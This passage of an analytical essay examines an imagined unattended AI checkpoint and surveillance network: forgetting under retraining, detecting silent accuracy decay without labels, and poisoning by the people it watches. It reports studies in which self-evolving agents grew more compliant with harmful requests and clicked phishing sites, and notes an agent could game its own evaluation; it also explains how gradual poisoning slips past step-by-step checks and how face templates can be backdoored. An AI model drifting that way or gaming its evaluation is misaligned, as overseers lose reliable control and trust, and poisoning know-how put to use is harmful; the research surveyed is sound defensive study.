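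The checkpoint network has two jobs: matching faces against a watch list and deciding who belongs on it. Matching faces requires no information about anyone's opinions. But if the AI adds names based on messages, associations or past arrests, it depends on data that repression distorts. A network that only enforced a fixed list would avoid this problem but miss every opponent who emerged after the list was made.

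Removing staff would at least eliminate one source of bad data, tampering by local officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that these officials hide or exaggerate threats to please their superiors. During a bank crisis in Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

### Human censors in China

China still uses people alongside its censorship AI. In a March essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) explains that AI scans posts first and human reviewers make the final judgments, particularly in ambiguous cases. Law also cites the research group InterSecLab's analysis of leaked documents, which found a similar arrangement in the surveillance systems China exports, with human analysts reviewing alerts and adjusting the system's sensitivity.

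Law attributes the continued need for people partly to coded language. Chinese internet users keep inventing puns and euphemisms, and posts on foreign platforms are only partly useful for learning them because people write differently there. Foreign workers hired to produce sensitive examples often lack the necessary cultural knowledge. In the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

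Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes that human ingenuity will stay ahead of the machines. The essay does not test how well the newest models understand coded language, and these models may be able to work out many euphemisms from context. There is stronger evidence that humans are still involved than that they will always be needed.

Better language skills would not settle every case. In September 2025, a live broadcast caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the remark surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and the messaging service WeChat began blocking private jokes about immortality. Those jokes would have been harmless a week earlier. Officials had changed what was allowed, and an unattended censor would need either a person to tell it about the change or a reliable way to predict what the leadership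 would want. That person would not need to be an engineer and could be the ruler or an aide.

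## Forgetting and behavioural drift under repeated retraining

Retraining can damage a model even when the data is accurate and up to date, because the model may lose something it already had when it learns something new. The checkpoint network runs this risk each time it retrains, which is 120 times in ten years. The damage takes four forms, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

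| Problem | What happens | Example in the checkpoint network |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Training on new data destroys an earlier ability | After a winter of scarves, the recogniser can no longer match people in sunglasses |
| Loss of plasticity | The model gets worse at learning anything new | The recogniser adapts poorly to new cameras, however many pictures it gets |
| Flips | Single cases go from right to wrong while the average holds steady or rises | The recogniser improves overall but stops matching one man it had matched for years |
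| Behavioural drift | The model keeps its abilities but changes what it is willing to do | The dispatch agent can still ask for a second match before sending a patrol, but no longer does |

Model collapse also removes rare cases, but it does so through synthetic data. Forgetting can happen when every example is real.

### How new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. Many tasks share the same weights, so changing them for one task can make the network worse at another.

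Suppose a very small model decides how many patrols a gate needs. Its two inputs, each 1 or 0, indicate whether there is a crowd and whether several people in it match the watch list.

patrols = *w*₁ × crowd + *w*₂ × matches

The model first learns from an evacuation, when a crowd without matches needed two patrols to direct traffic. It ends up with *w*₁ = 2 for the crowd and *w*₂ = 0 for the matches. Then it trains only on riots, when a crowd with matches needed six patrols. It initially answers two, which is four too low. Both weights affect that answer equally, so ordinary training raises each by two, to *w*₁ = 4 and *w*₂ = 2. The model now handles riots correctly but sends four patrols to an evacuation instead of two. Weights of 2 and 4 would have worked for both, but 4 and 2 fit the riot data equally well.

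Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that do a task equally well, so a good setting for the new task probably lies close to the old one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced a way to find it called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the model learns new task B, training minimises its error on B plus a penalty for moving weights that mattered to old task A:

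loss = *L*_B(θ) + Σ*ᵢ* (λ/2) × *Fᵢ* × (θ*ᵢ* − θ\*_A,*ᵢ*)²

- *L*_B(θ) is the error on the new task with weights θ.
- θ*ᵢ* − θ\*_A,*ᵢ* is how far weight *i* has moved from its value at the end of the old task. Squaring it makes large moves much more costly than small ones.
- *Fᵢ*, the Fisher information, is the importance of weight *i* to the old task. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's answers on the old data.
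- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. In the patrol model, *F* is 1 for the crowd weight and 0 for the matches weight, because the evacuation data included no matches. The table shows the results of training on riots with and without the penalty. The middle row gives both weights the same importance, with λ = 2 and half the squared error as the loss.

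| Protection | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Patrols sent to an evacuation (should be 2) | Patrols sent to a riot (should be 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| EWC | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Real tasks rarely separate this neatly, and some weights matter to both. Still, the method worked in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments. Without EWC, a model training on ten Atari games in turn never learned to play more than one at a time, while with it the model learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated the work on images of handwritten digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025). They again found much less forgetting, though the model learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

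### What each protection needs

The older remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into each new round of training. If the patrol model trained on evacuations and riots together, it would reach 2 and 4 without any penalty.

| Method | What the system stores | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Two numbers per weight: its old value and its importance | Labelled examples of the old task once, to calculate importance |
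| Replay | A sample of old examples | A correct answer for every stored example, for as long as replay continues |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data grows with the number of tasks. Storage is a minor expense for the checkpoint network. At 100 kilobytes each, three million pictures a month take up 3.6 terabytes a year. Correct labels are much harder to get, so the best material for replay is the original human-labelled data, which the network should keep anyway to guard against model collapse.

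EWC also depends on identifying when one task ends and another begins, which is obvious in a laboratory but not in deployment. In the Atari experiment, a separate component identified the current game, and EWC's penalty protected a game only after the model had seen 20 million frames of it. Under a similar threshold, an ability learned from one unusual day of data might never be protected.

The network could also train a fresh model every month on everything it has stored. This avoids overwriting because the model trains on old and new examples together, but it takes far more computing power and still depends on the old labels.

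### When a model stops learning

Starting from a fresh model also deals with loss of plasticity, which comes from training the same model for too long. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained with standard methods gradually lose the ability to learn, until a deep network does no better than a shallow one. This happened in image recognition and reinforcement learning problems, across many variations of model and training method.

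The 2023 preprint *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* describes a test in which a model learned a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder, but the model had become worse at learning them.

Penalising large weights helped considerably, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. Software can apply all these remedies without ground truth or human help, so loss of plasticity is probably the least serious of the four problems for an unattended system. At one retraining a month, the checkpoint network would also take 167 years to be retrained 2,000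 times, although a month of training on millions of pictures may reduce a model's ability to learn more than one of these small tasks did.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Large models go through several rounds of further training after they first learn from text or images. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that each round can erode what earlier ones established. The two main training methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce supplied answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

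In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained dozens of versions of a small language model with each method on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old abilities.

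Reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting than supervised training because it changes the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the KL divergence, which measures how much the retrained model's answers to the new task differ from the original model's. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while supervised training can use answers the model would rarely or never give. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct labels that required the least change caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

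*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the advantage mainly to training on the model's own output. In reinforcement learning, something outside the model scores each answer, which helps guard against the model collapse that such training can cause. The checkpoint network has such checks for code and travel times, but not for faces.

Later work has weakened the claim that reinforcement learning solves the problem of forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that some earlier tests used data sets two to seven years older than the model, so the model's original training may have included similar material. They instead trained a model on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical images and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO in the table are two common forms of reinforcement learning.

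| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they lost 11 to 14 points. With GRPO, the model finished at 15% on navigation, below the 21% it had scored before any of this training. Limiting how far the model's answers on the current task may move, a common safeguard, did not reliably help. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on changes in how the model handles old tasks, and that these changes show up on the current task only if it resembles the old ones.

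CPO is related to EWC. It tracks which weights changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them, without storing old data. The result is impressive, but the same team designed both the method and the benchmark, and the largest model they tested has eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

Models retain some abilities better than others when they are retrained. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning caused almost no loss in instruction following, a skill that nearly every task uses.

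### Flips behind a rising average

A model can forget even when its training data never change. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning on a fixed set and found that many alternated between solved and unsolved while average performance improved.

The overall change in success rate can be split into two parts. Attained gain is how far each problem's success rate rose from its starting point to its best level so far, averaged over all problems. Unrecovered loss is how far the rate has fallen from that best level.

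overall improvement = attained gain − unrecovered loss

In the study, the largest model trained on mathematics gained 28.2 points but lost 17.5 that it did not recover, for a net improvement of 10.7. Someone watching only the average would have seen steady progress and missed that the model had lost well over half of what it gained.

The cause is that this kind of training learns only from problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The model tries each problem several times, and training compares the successful attempts with the failures. If every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare, so the problem drops out of training and the model can lose the ability to solve it. If every attempt then fails, there is again nothing to compare, and the model may never recover the ability. Losses were especially large on problems that the model solved only occasionally at the start.

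Replay helped here too. Shen and colleagues stored solutions that had passed an automatic check and kept training the model on them, favouring problems with low success rates. In the mathematics example, the attained gain fell to 22.1 points, but the unrecovered loss fell to 4.5, so the overall improvement rose to 17.6. Unrecovered loss fell in seven of eight combinations of model and task. In the eighth, the model had stopped learning early under ordinary training, so there was little loss for replay to reduce.

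The order of the data also affects how much a model forgets. In a supervised version of the experiment, models forgot more when they saw successful solutions in the order the original training had produced them than when they saw the same solutions shuffled. A checkpoint network that trains on January's data, then February's, and so on, is using the riskier order. It could shuffle data from earlier months in with the new data, which is a form of replay.

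### Drift in what an agent will do

Forgetting reduces what a model can do, while drift changes how it uses the abilities it still has. Most evidence on drift comes from self-evolving agents, which update themselves from their own experience. Some of these agents retrain their weights, while others only save notes, instructions or tools for later use.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested both kinds. Some models invented their own practice tasks, mostly in coding and planning, and trained on them. All of these models scored worse on standard safety tests, which mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids unsafe actions. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, safety tended to fall further as training went on. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, stopped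 refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

In the study, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work. The summaries alone caused this drop, as the agent's weights had not been retrained.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same effect in seven models that gathered notes only from harmless tasks. In a simulated household, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply early on, then levelled off and never returned to its starting level. Safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps. To test whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. On a set of harmful web tasks,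 GPT-4o's compliance was 37% without notes, 51% with notes and 38% with the extra instructions.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this happens because notes from completed tasks record how to act but almost nothing about when to stop. Adding notes about refusals made the agents comply with harmful requests less often, but they then refused harmless requests as well.

A ruler might not mind an agent that refuses less, but these agents became more compliant with whoever gave the instructions, including the owner of a phishing site, and not more loyal to anyone. The same process could also weaken rules the ruler does want, such as requiring a second match before a patrol stops a government car.

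How often this happens in ordinary use is much less certain. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-evolving agents with copies that could not update themselves. The evolving agents failed 43.9% of safety tests and the fixed copies failed none, but this gap overstates the effect because the researchers had searched for cases in which only the evolving agent failed. Across all 3,435 test candidates from that search, the evolving agents failed 32% and the fixed copies 24%. This difference is real, but the candidates still came from a search for failures, so neither figure shows how often agents fail in everyday work.

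In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody has yet established how common drift is without an attacker. A clean test would give an agent a stream of ordinary work, keep the safety questions, permissions and scoring fixed, and record which updates the agent accepted and rejected. The scoring has to stay fixed because an agent that helps revise its own evaluation can appear to improve when only the standard has changed. Experiments so far establish that harmless experience can make agents less safe, so drift is a serious possibility for an unattended system, but there is not enough evidence to predict how fast it would happen.

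### Why an evacuation is easy to forget

Suppose a flood forces the city to evacuate in the checkpoint network's first year, while engineers are still there. The engineers teach the models that a slow trip in a huge crowd is normal during an evacuation and that patrols should keep the roads open. Then the engineers leave, and the next flood comes ten years later.

After ten years at three million pictures a month, the 100,000 records from the day of the evacuation make up 1 in 3,600 of the total. If the network replays 300,000 old records chosen at random each month, about 83 will come from the evacuation, alongside three million new ones. Replay that favours rare situations would include more of them, but the AI would have to recognise the evacuation as a separate situation worth keeping.

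If we assume that each retraining has a 1% chance of breaking the evacuation behaviour and that nothing restores it, the chance that it is broken after 120 retrainings is 70%. The same fault in everyday matching would show up in the next day's figures, and the network could roll back the retraining, but there are no such figures for evacuations. Even total failure on one day in ten years would lower average daily performance over that period by less than 0.03%.

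The problem would first become visible during the next flood, when a risk model that had gone back to treating slow trips as suspicious could flag tens of thousands of people stuck in traffic. The dispatch software would then start sending its 150 patrols to stop them. Replaying the first evacuation as a test before every deployment could prevent this, if the engineers had saved the records and written down what the network should do.

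## Detecting falling accuracy when correct answers are unavailable

The forgotten evacuation is an example of silent decay, in which a system's accuracy falls while it keeps producing output and no alarm sounds. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. Those 19 were discovered through audits, manual reviews or user complaints. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because undiscovered incidents never become public.

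An unattended system has no one to check its answers, so it has to estimate its accuracy from its inputs and outputs. This works fairly well for some kinds of change and not at all for others.

### Silent decay in four hospital systems

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for their first 18 to 24 months in service. All four got worse, even though nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time.

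The table gives each system's AUROC and calibration slope before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

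| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Delay before the correct answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In the first six months, the sepsis model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its risk estimates were already inaccurate. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have noticed the problem late. Missing inputs and delayed data gave an earlier warning, and software can monitor both without the correct answers. That finding is a correlation across four systems in one organisation, so it may not hold elsewhere.

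Models often lose accuracy over time, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found such a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data set, but cautions against reading this as the share of deployed tools that will degrade. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide.

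### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. In the table, *x* is an input, such as a picture or a travel record, and *y* is its correct answer.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example in the checkpoint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The chance of each answer for a given input, p(*y* given *x*) | More people wear scarves |
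| Label shift | How common each answer is | What the inputs look like for a given answer, p(*x* given *y*) | Twice as many wanted people travel, looking and behaving as before |
| Concept shift | The chance of each answer for a given input | Possibly all the inputs | Night trips that used to mean smuggling are now legal deliveries |

In practice, these kinds of shift often occur together. An epidemic, for example, makes a disease more common, while mutations may also change its symptoms (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*).

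Concept shift also affects policing. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) found that the links between risk factors and later arrest changed from one birth cohort to the next, so models that rely on those factors are prone to large, systematic errors.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Suppose a risk model checks 1,000 vans a day for smuggling and flags the 400 that travel at night. In world A, smugglers still drive most of the night vans. In world B, the smugglers have left, and legal deliveries to a new market use the same kinds of van at the same hours.

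| | Vans | Model is right in world A | Model is right in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 380 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 570 | 570 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 600 (60%) |

The pictures, travel records and flags are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 95% would be 35 points too high in world B. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 77.5%, would still be wrong by 17.5 points in either world.

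Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption that fixes how the correct answers relate to those inputs. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs.

The choice of assumption can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that when engineers last checked, half the vans travelled at night, and 90% of night vans and 30% of day vans carried smuggled goods. A model that flags every night van was right 80% of the time. The share of night vans has since risen to 62.5%.

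- Under covariate shift, each kind of van is as likely to be smuggling as before. Accuracy rises to 0.625 × 90% + 0.375 × 70% = 82.5%.
- Under label shift, there are more night vans because smugglers now drive 80% of all vans instead of 60%. The model still catches 75% of smugglers and clears 87.5% of other drivers, so accuracy falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 87.5% = 77.5%.

Both calculations are standard and use the same data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have so far studied label-free estimates mainly under strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

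### Tests for changed inputs

The simplest monitor stores a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. It compares each new batch of data with that sample and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be explained by chance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes shifts in inputs and predictions as common stand-ins for accuracy, because correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running.

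These tests assume that accuracy falls when, and only when, the data change. But *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that they ignore the model's performance, so they can raise alarms over harmless changes. New paint on the checkpoint barriers, for example, would alter every picture without making any face harder to recognise. In the example with two worlds, the tests would raise no alarm about a move from A to B.

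Automatic measures of output quality can rise while accuracy falls. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this happened with two such measures as language models' conversations grew longer. The researchers also evaluated drift tests for early detection in three ways, and no test passed any of them. One difficulty was that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, before a detector had a normal period to compare with.

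### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. Garg and colleagues use it to estimate accuracy in three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases kept out of training. Suppose it is 95%.
2. Find the confidence that 95% of those cases exceed, for example 0.70.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled cases exceed 0.70. If 88% do, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

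This assumes that confidence falls at the same rate as accuracy. On most of the benchmarks, the estimates were wrong by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The errors rose to about 7 to 18 points when the new pictures showed new varieties of classes the model had learned, such as dog breeds missing from its training data.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improved on this by adjusting confidence separately for each class and combining several estimates. Across 197 shifts in three classification tasks, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of its best method's errors were below 10 points.

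However, overall accuracy is a poor measure of the checkpoint network's performance. With ten wanted people among 100,000 travellers, a network that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate. Sensitivity (the share of wanted people it flags) and precision (the share of flagged people who are wanted) are more useful. Li and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 points for precision.

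The old recogniser had a sensitivity of 69% and a precision of about 5%, so errors of that size would make the estimates nearly useless. Errors on such a rare class could differ from those in the benchmark, but Li and colleagues advise treating precision estimates for very rare classes only as a rough indication. They also recommend manual review or extra labels when estimated performance drops too low or different confidence measures disagree, but the network has nobody to do the reviewing or labelling.

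### Disagreement between models

Models that learned from the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and differ more on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, used this to build a monitor called D3M, which works as follows:

1. Train a model whose final layer can generate many slightly different versions of its answers.
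2. Draw many small samples of familiar data. For each sample, record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model.
3. In service, calculate the same figure for a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it is higher than 90% of the recorded figures.

The researchers tested D3M on three data sets where a model's accuracy was known to have fallen. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm after 50 unlabelled cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and further training while the system is in service.

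| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests for changed data | 27–98% | 4–12% | 23–89% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The target false alarm rate was 10% for all the methods, so the tests for changed data did no better than chance on the photographs. On the heart records, however, one of these tests beat both disagreement methods, and D3M's results varied widely between runs. D3M raised few alarms on several years of hospital records in which the data changed but accuracy barely did. False alarms in such cases might lead an unattended system to retrain a working model unnecessarily.

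Comparing the versions, like comparing two recognisers trained on the same data, cannot reveal a shared mistake, such as flagging the night vans in world B. Garg and colleagues also estimated the error rate from how often two models disagreed. On unfamiliar varieties, this estimate was off by 21 to 30 points.

### Limiting false alarms over years of monitoring

A monitor that runs for years has many chances to raise a false alarm. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). An unattended system might respond to each one by retraining or rolling back a healthy model.

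Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a sequential test, which remains valid under continuous checking. It uses labelled data to calculate the highest plausible value of the model's initial error rate. As new labelled cases arrive, it updates the lowest plausible value of the current error rate, using a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this lowest value exceeds the initial highest value by more than a chosen tolerance. The operator can limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to 5%, whatever kind of shift occurs. The method still needs correct answers, but they can arrive late.

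To detect falling accuracy without correct answers, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues trained a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024). Their test tracks how often the second model predicts such an error. The test's limit on false alarms holds only if the second model does not start wrongly flagging a larger share of the cases that the first model gets right.

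The researchers tried this on US census data, with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They trained each model on 2014 data from one state and applied it to other states and years. The test caught 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, it raised the alarm 427 cases after the shift began, or about six minutes at the checkpoint network's pace. Missed shifts are therefore a bigger problem than slow detection. The test would also miss the move to world B, because the second model would still predict that night vans were easy cases.

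### How long a few audits take to find a decline

Properly checking a small random sample of cases provides enough correct answers to make these assumptions unnecessary, but it usually requires people. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that once radiologists stop reading the X-rays, a hospital can no longer compare their reports with the AI's. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal.

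Suppose an official audits 20 of the network's decisions a week, and accuracy drops from 95% to 90%. After nine weeks the official has audited 180 cases and would expect nine errors at the old accuracy and 18 at the new one. A rule that raises an alarm at 15 or more errors has an 81% chance of catching the drop and a 4% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. These are close to the usual standards of 80% power (the chance of detecting a real change) and a 5% false alarm rate.

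In nine weeks, the network would make another 180 code changes and retrain its models about twice. By then, the faulty version might already have been replaced, or later versions might have been trained on its labels. Smaller declines take longer to detect, because halving a drop roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. At 20 audits a week, a fall from 95% to 94% would take about three years to detect. At 200 audits a week, the original drop would be detectable in under a week, but auditing would take ten times the work.

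The auditors would not have to be engineers. A clerk who can establish a traveller's identity could supply the label, although a ruler would then depend on the clerk's honesty.

### Why detention rarely produces a correction

Auditors would struggle to check the network's decisions about who is dangerous. Suppose the risk model flags a man for planning a protest, and a patrol detains him. The detention prevents anyone from seeing whether he would have stayed at home that week, which would have shown that the model was wrong. He may insist he is innocent, but so might a guilty man. In a country with independent courts, a judge might examine the case and record a mistake. Without such a process, the system logs the stop as another success, and a forced confession would make the wrong label look certain.

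Even good records can lack the correct answers. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* analysed 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, using later arrests as a stand-in for later offences. The data did not show who had actually reoffended, so the researchers had to simulate reoffending.

Opponents the system misses are even harder to count. Someone who is secretly organising against the government but scores as safe looks the same in the log as a loyal citizen until they act. The correct labels may then arrive all at once, during an uprising. Random audits would seldom find such people earlier, just as random stops seldom find anyone on the watch list.

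### Tasks with quick and objective feedback

In other parts of the network, correct answers are available without human review. A patrol vehicle's position shows whether it reached its destination, and the network sends out 150 patrols a day. If the share that arrive fell from 95% to 90%, the same 180 cases would accumulate in just over a day. Software could then roll back the last update before the fault did much damage. Failed cameras, flat batteries and gates that do not open are equally easy to detect. But this feedback shows only whether a machine carried out its instructions, so a patrol that reaches the wrong person's home still counts as a success.

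Face matching falls in between. If patrols can read the chip in a genuine identity card, the network can identify which of its 142 daily flags were false matches and measure its precision. It has no such check for the three wanted people a day who pass through without a flag. Its sensitivity could therefore fall for years, and any resulting change in the number of flags or in precision would not identify the cause.

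## Poisoning of self-updating systems by the people they target

The checkpoint network learns from pictures and travel records of the people it watches. Everyone who passes a gate therefore supplies new training data, and some of those people have reason to mislead the network. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers usually can't reach a stored training database but may be able to supply new data.

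### Evasion and poisoning

In a poisoning attack, people plant data so that the next update makes the system worse or biases it in a chosen way. For example, smugglers might send harmless traffic along a route for months so that the next risk model treats heavy night traffic there as normal. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which someone fools the current model without changing it, as when a wanted man covers his face to get past a gate.

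People can evade a model that never changes, but they can poison a model through new data only if it keeps updating. When it updates automatically without human review, nobody checks odd data before the model learns from it.

People who poison a system may want it to miss cases or to raise false alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which a spam filter learned from junk messages stuffed with ordinary words, then blocked so much legitimate mail that a user would probably have turned it off. Large numbers of false flags would similarly divert the checkpoint network's 150 daily patrols from wanted people.

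Evasion can also harm the next model by accident, if the network labels masked opponents as innocent strangers. Self-censorship also damages the data unintentionally.

### Poisoning a little each week

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested poisoning on a detector that monitors an internet backbone for sudden surges, such as those caused by attacks that flood a target with traffic. The detector learned normal variation from one week's traffic and applied it the next week. A simulated attacker added extra traffic to a route in advance, so that the detector came to treat large swings there as normal.

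On 2004 data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks before poisoning. After a week in which the extra traffic raised average volume on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%.

The researchers also increased the extra traffic gradually. Each week, the detector discarded any data it had flagged as abnormal and retrained on the rest. When traffic on the links grew by 5% a week, the detector was missing 50% of attacks after three weeks, though it had discarded only about 5% of the added traffic. Each week's detector had learned from the previous week's poisoned data, so the next small increase looked normal. This test used artificial data because the real traffic varied too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. Poisoning could therefore take more or less time in practice.

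Any check that compares a new version only with its predecessor can miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose the checkpoint network rejects a retraining if it changes the number of flags at a gate by more than 2%. Poisoning that lowers the number by 2% a month would leave 78% of the original flags after one year, 30% after five and 9% after ten, without failing a check. Comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal the fall, though not its cause.

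### Why old data resists poisoning

Keeping old data makes gradual poisoning much harder. For example, a detector might average *n* past records and accept a new one only if it lies within a distance *r* of that average. To move the average by a distance *d*, an attacker adds records at the edge of the accepted range.

If each new record replaces a typical old one, it moves the average by *r*/*n*. If the detector keeps everything, each new record is a smaller share of the total than the last, so its effect shrinks:

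records needed when replacing old data = *n* × *d*/*r*

records needed when keeping old data ≈ *n* × (*e*^(*d*/*r*) − 1)

The table starts with 1,000 records and ignores genuine new data, which would pull the average back.

| Distance to move, as a multiple of *r* | Replacing old data | Keeping old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 22 million |

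Huang and colleagues report the same exponential growth for a detector that keeps all its data, but warn that the detector adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes. If the city opened a new bridge, the detector would resist learning the new routes just as it resists an attacker. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* finds that poisoning this type of detector works well when nothing constrains the attacker, but can be made arbitrarily difficult otherwise.

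### Face templates that update themselves

Some face-recognition systems store a template for each person and add new pictures to it automatically, which helps them recognise people who have aged or grown a beard. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) showed that an attacker could exploit this by using a series of disguises to gradually shift someone else's template, until the system accepts the attacker's undisguised face as well as the real person's.

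The researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim. Attackers who knew the recognition software succeeded in over 70% of cases in fewer than ten attempts. About 15% succeeded when they had to prepare on different software. Error rates for everyone else barely changed, so tracking average accuracy would probably not reveal the attack. The researchers added the disguises to photographs digitally, and a real attacker in front of a camera would probably do worse.

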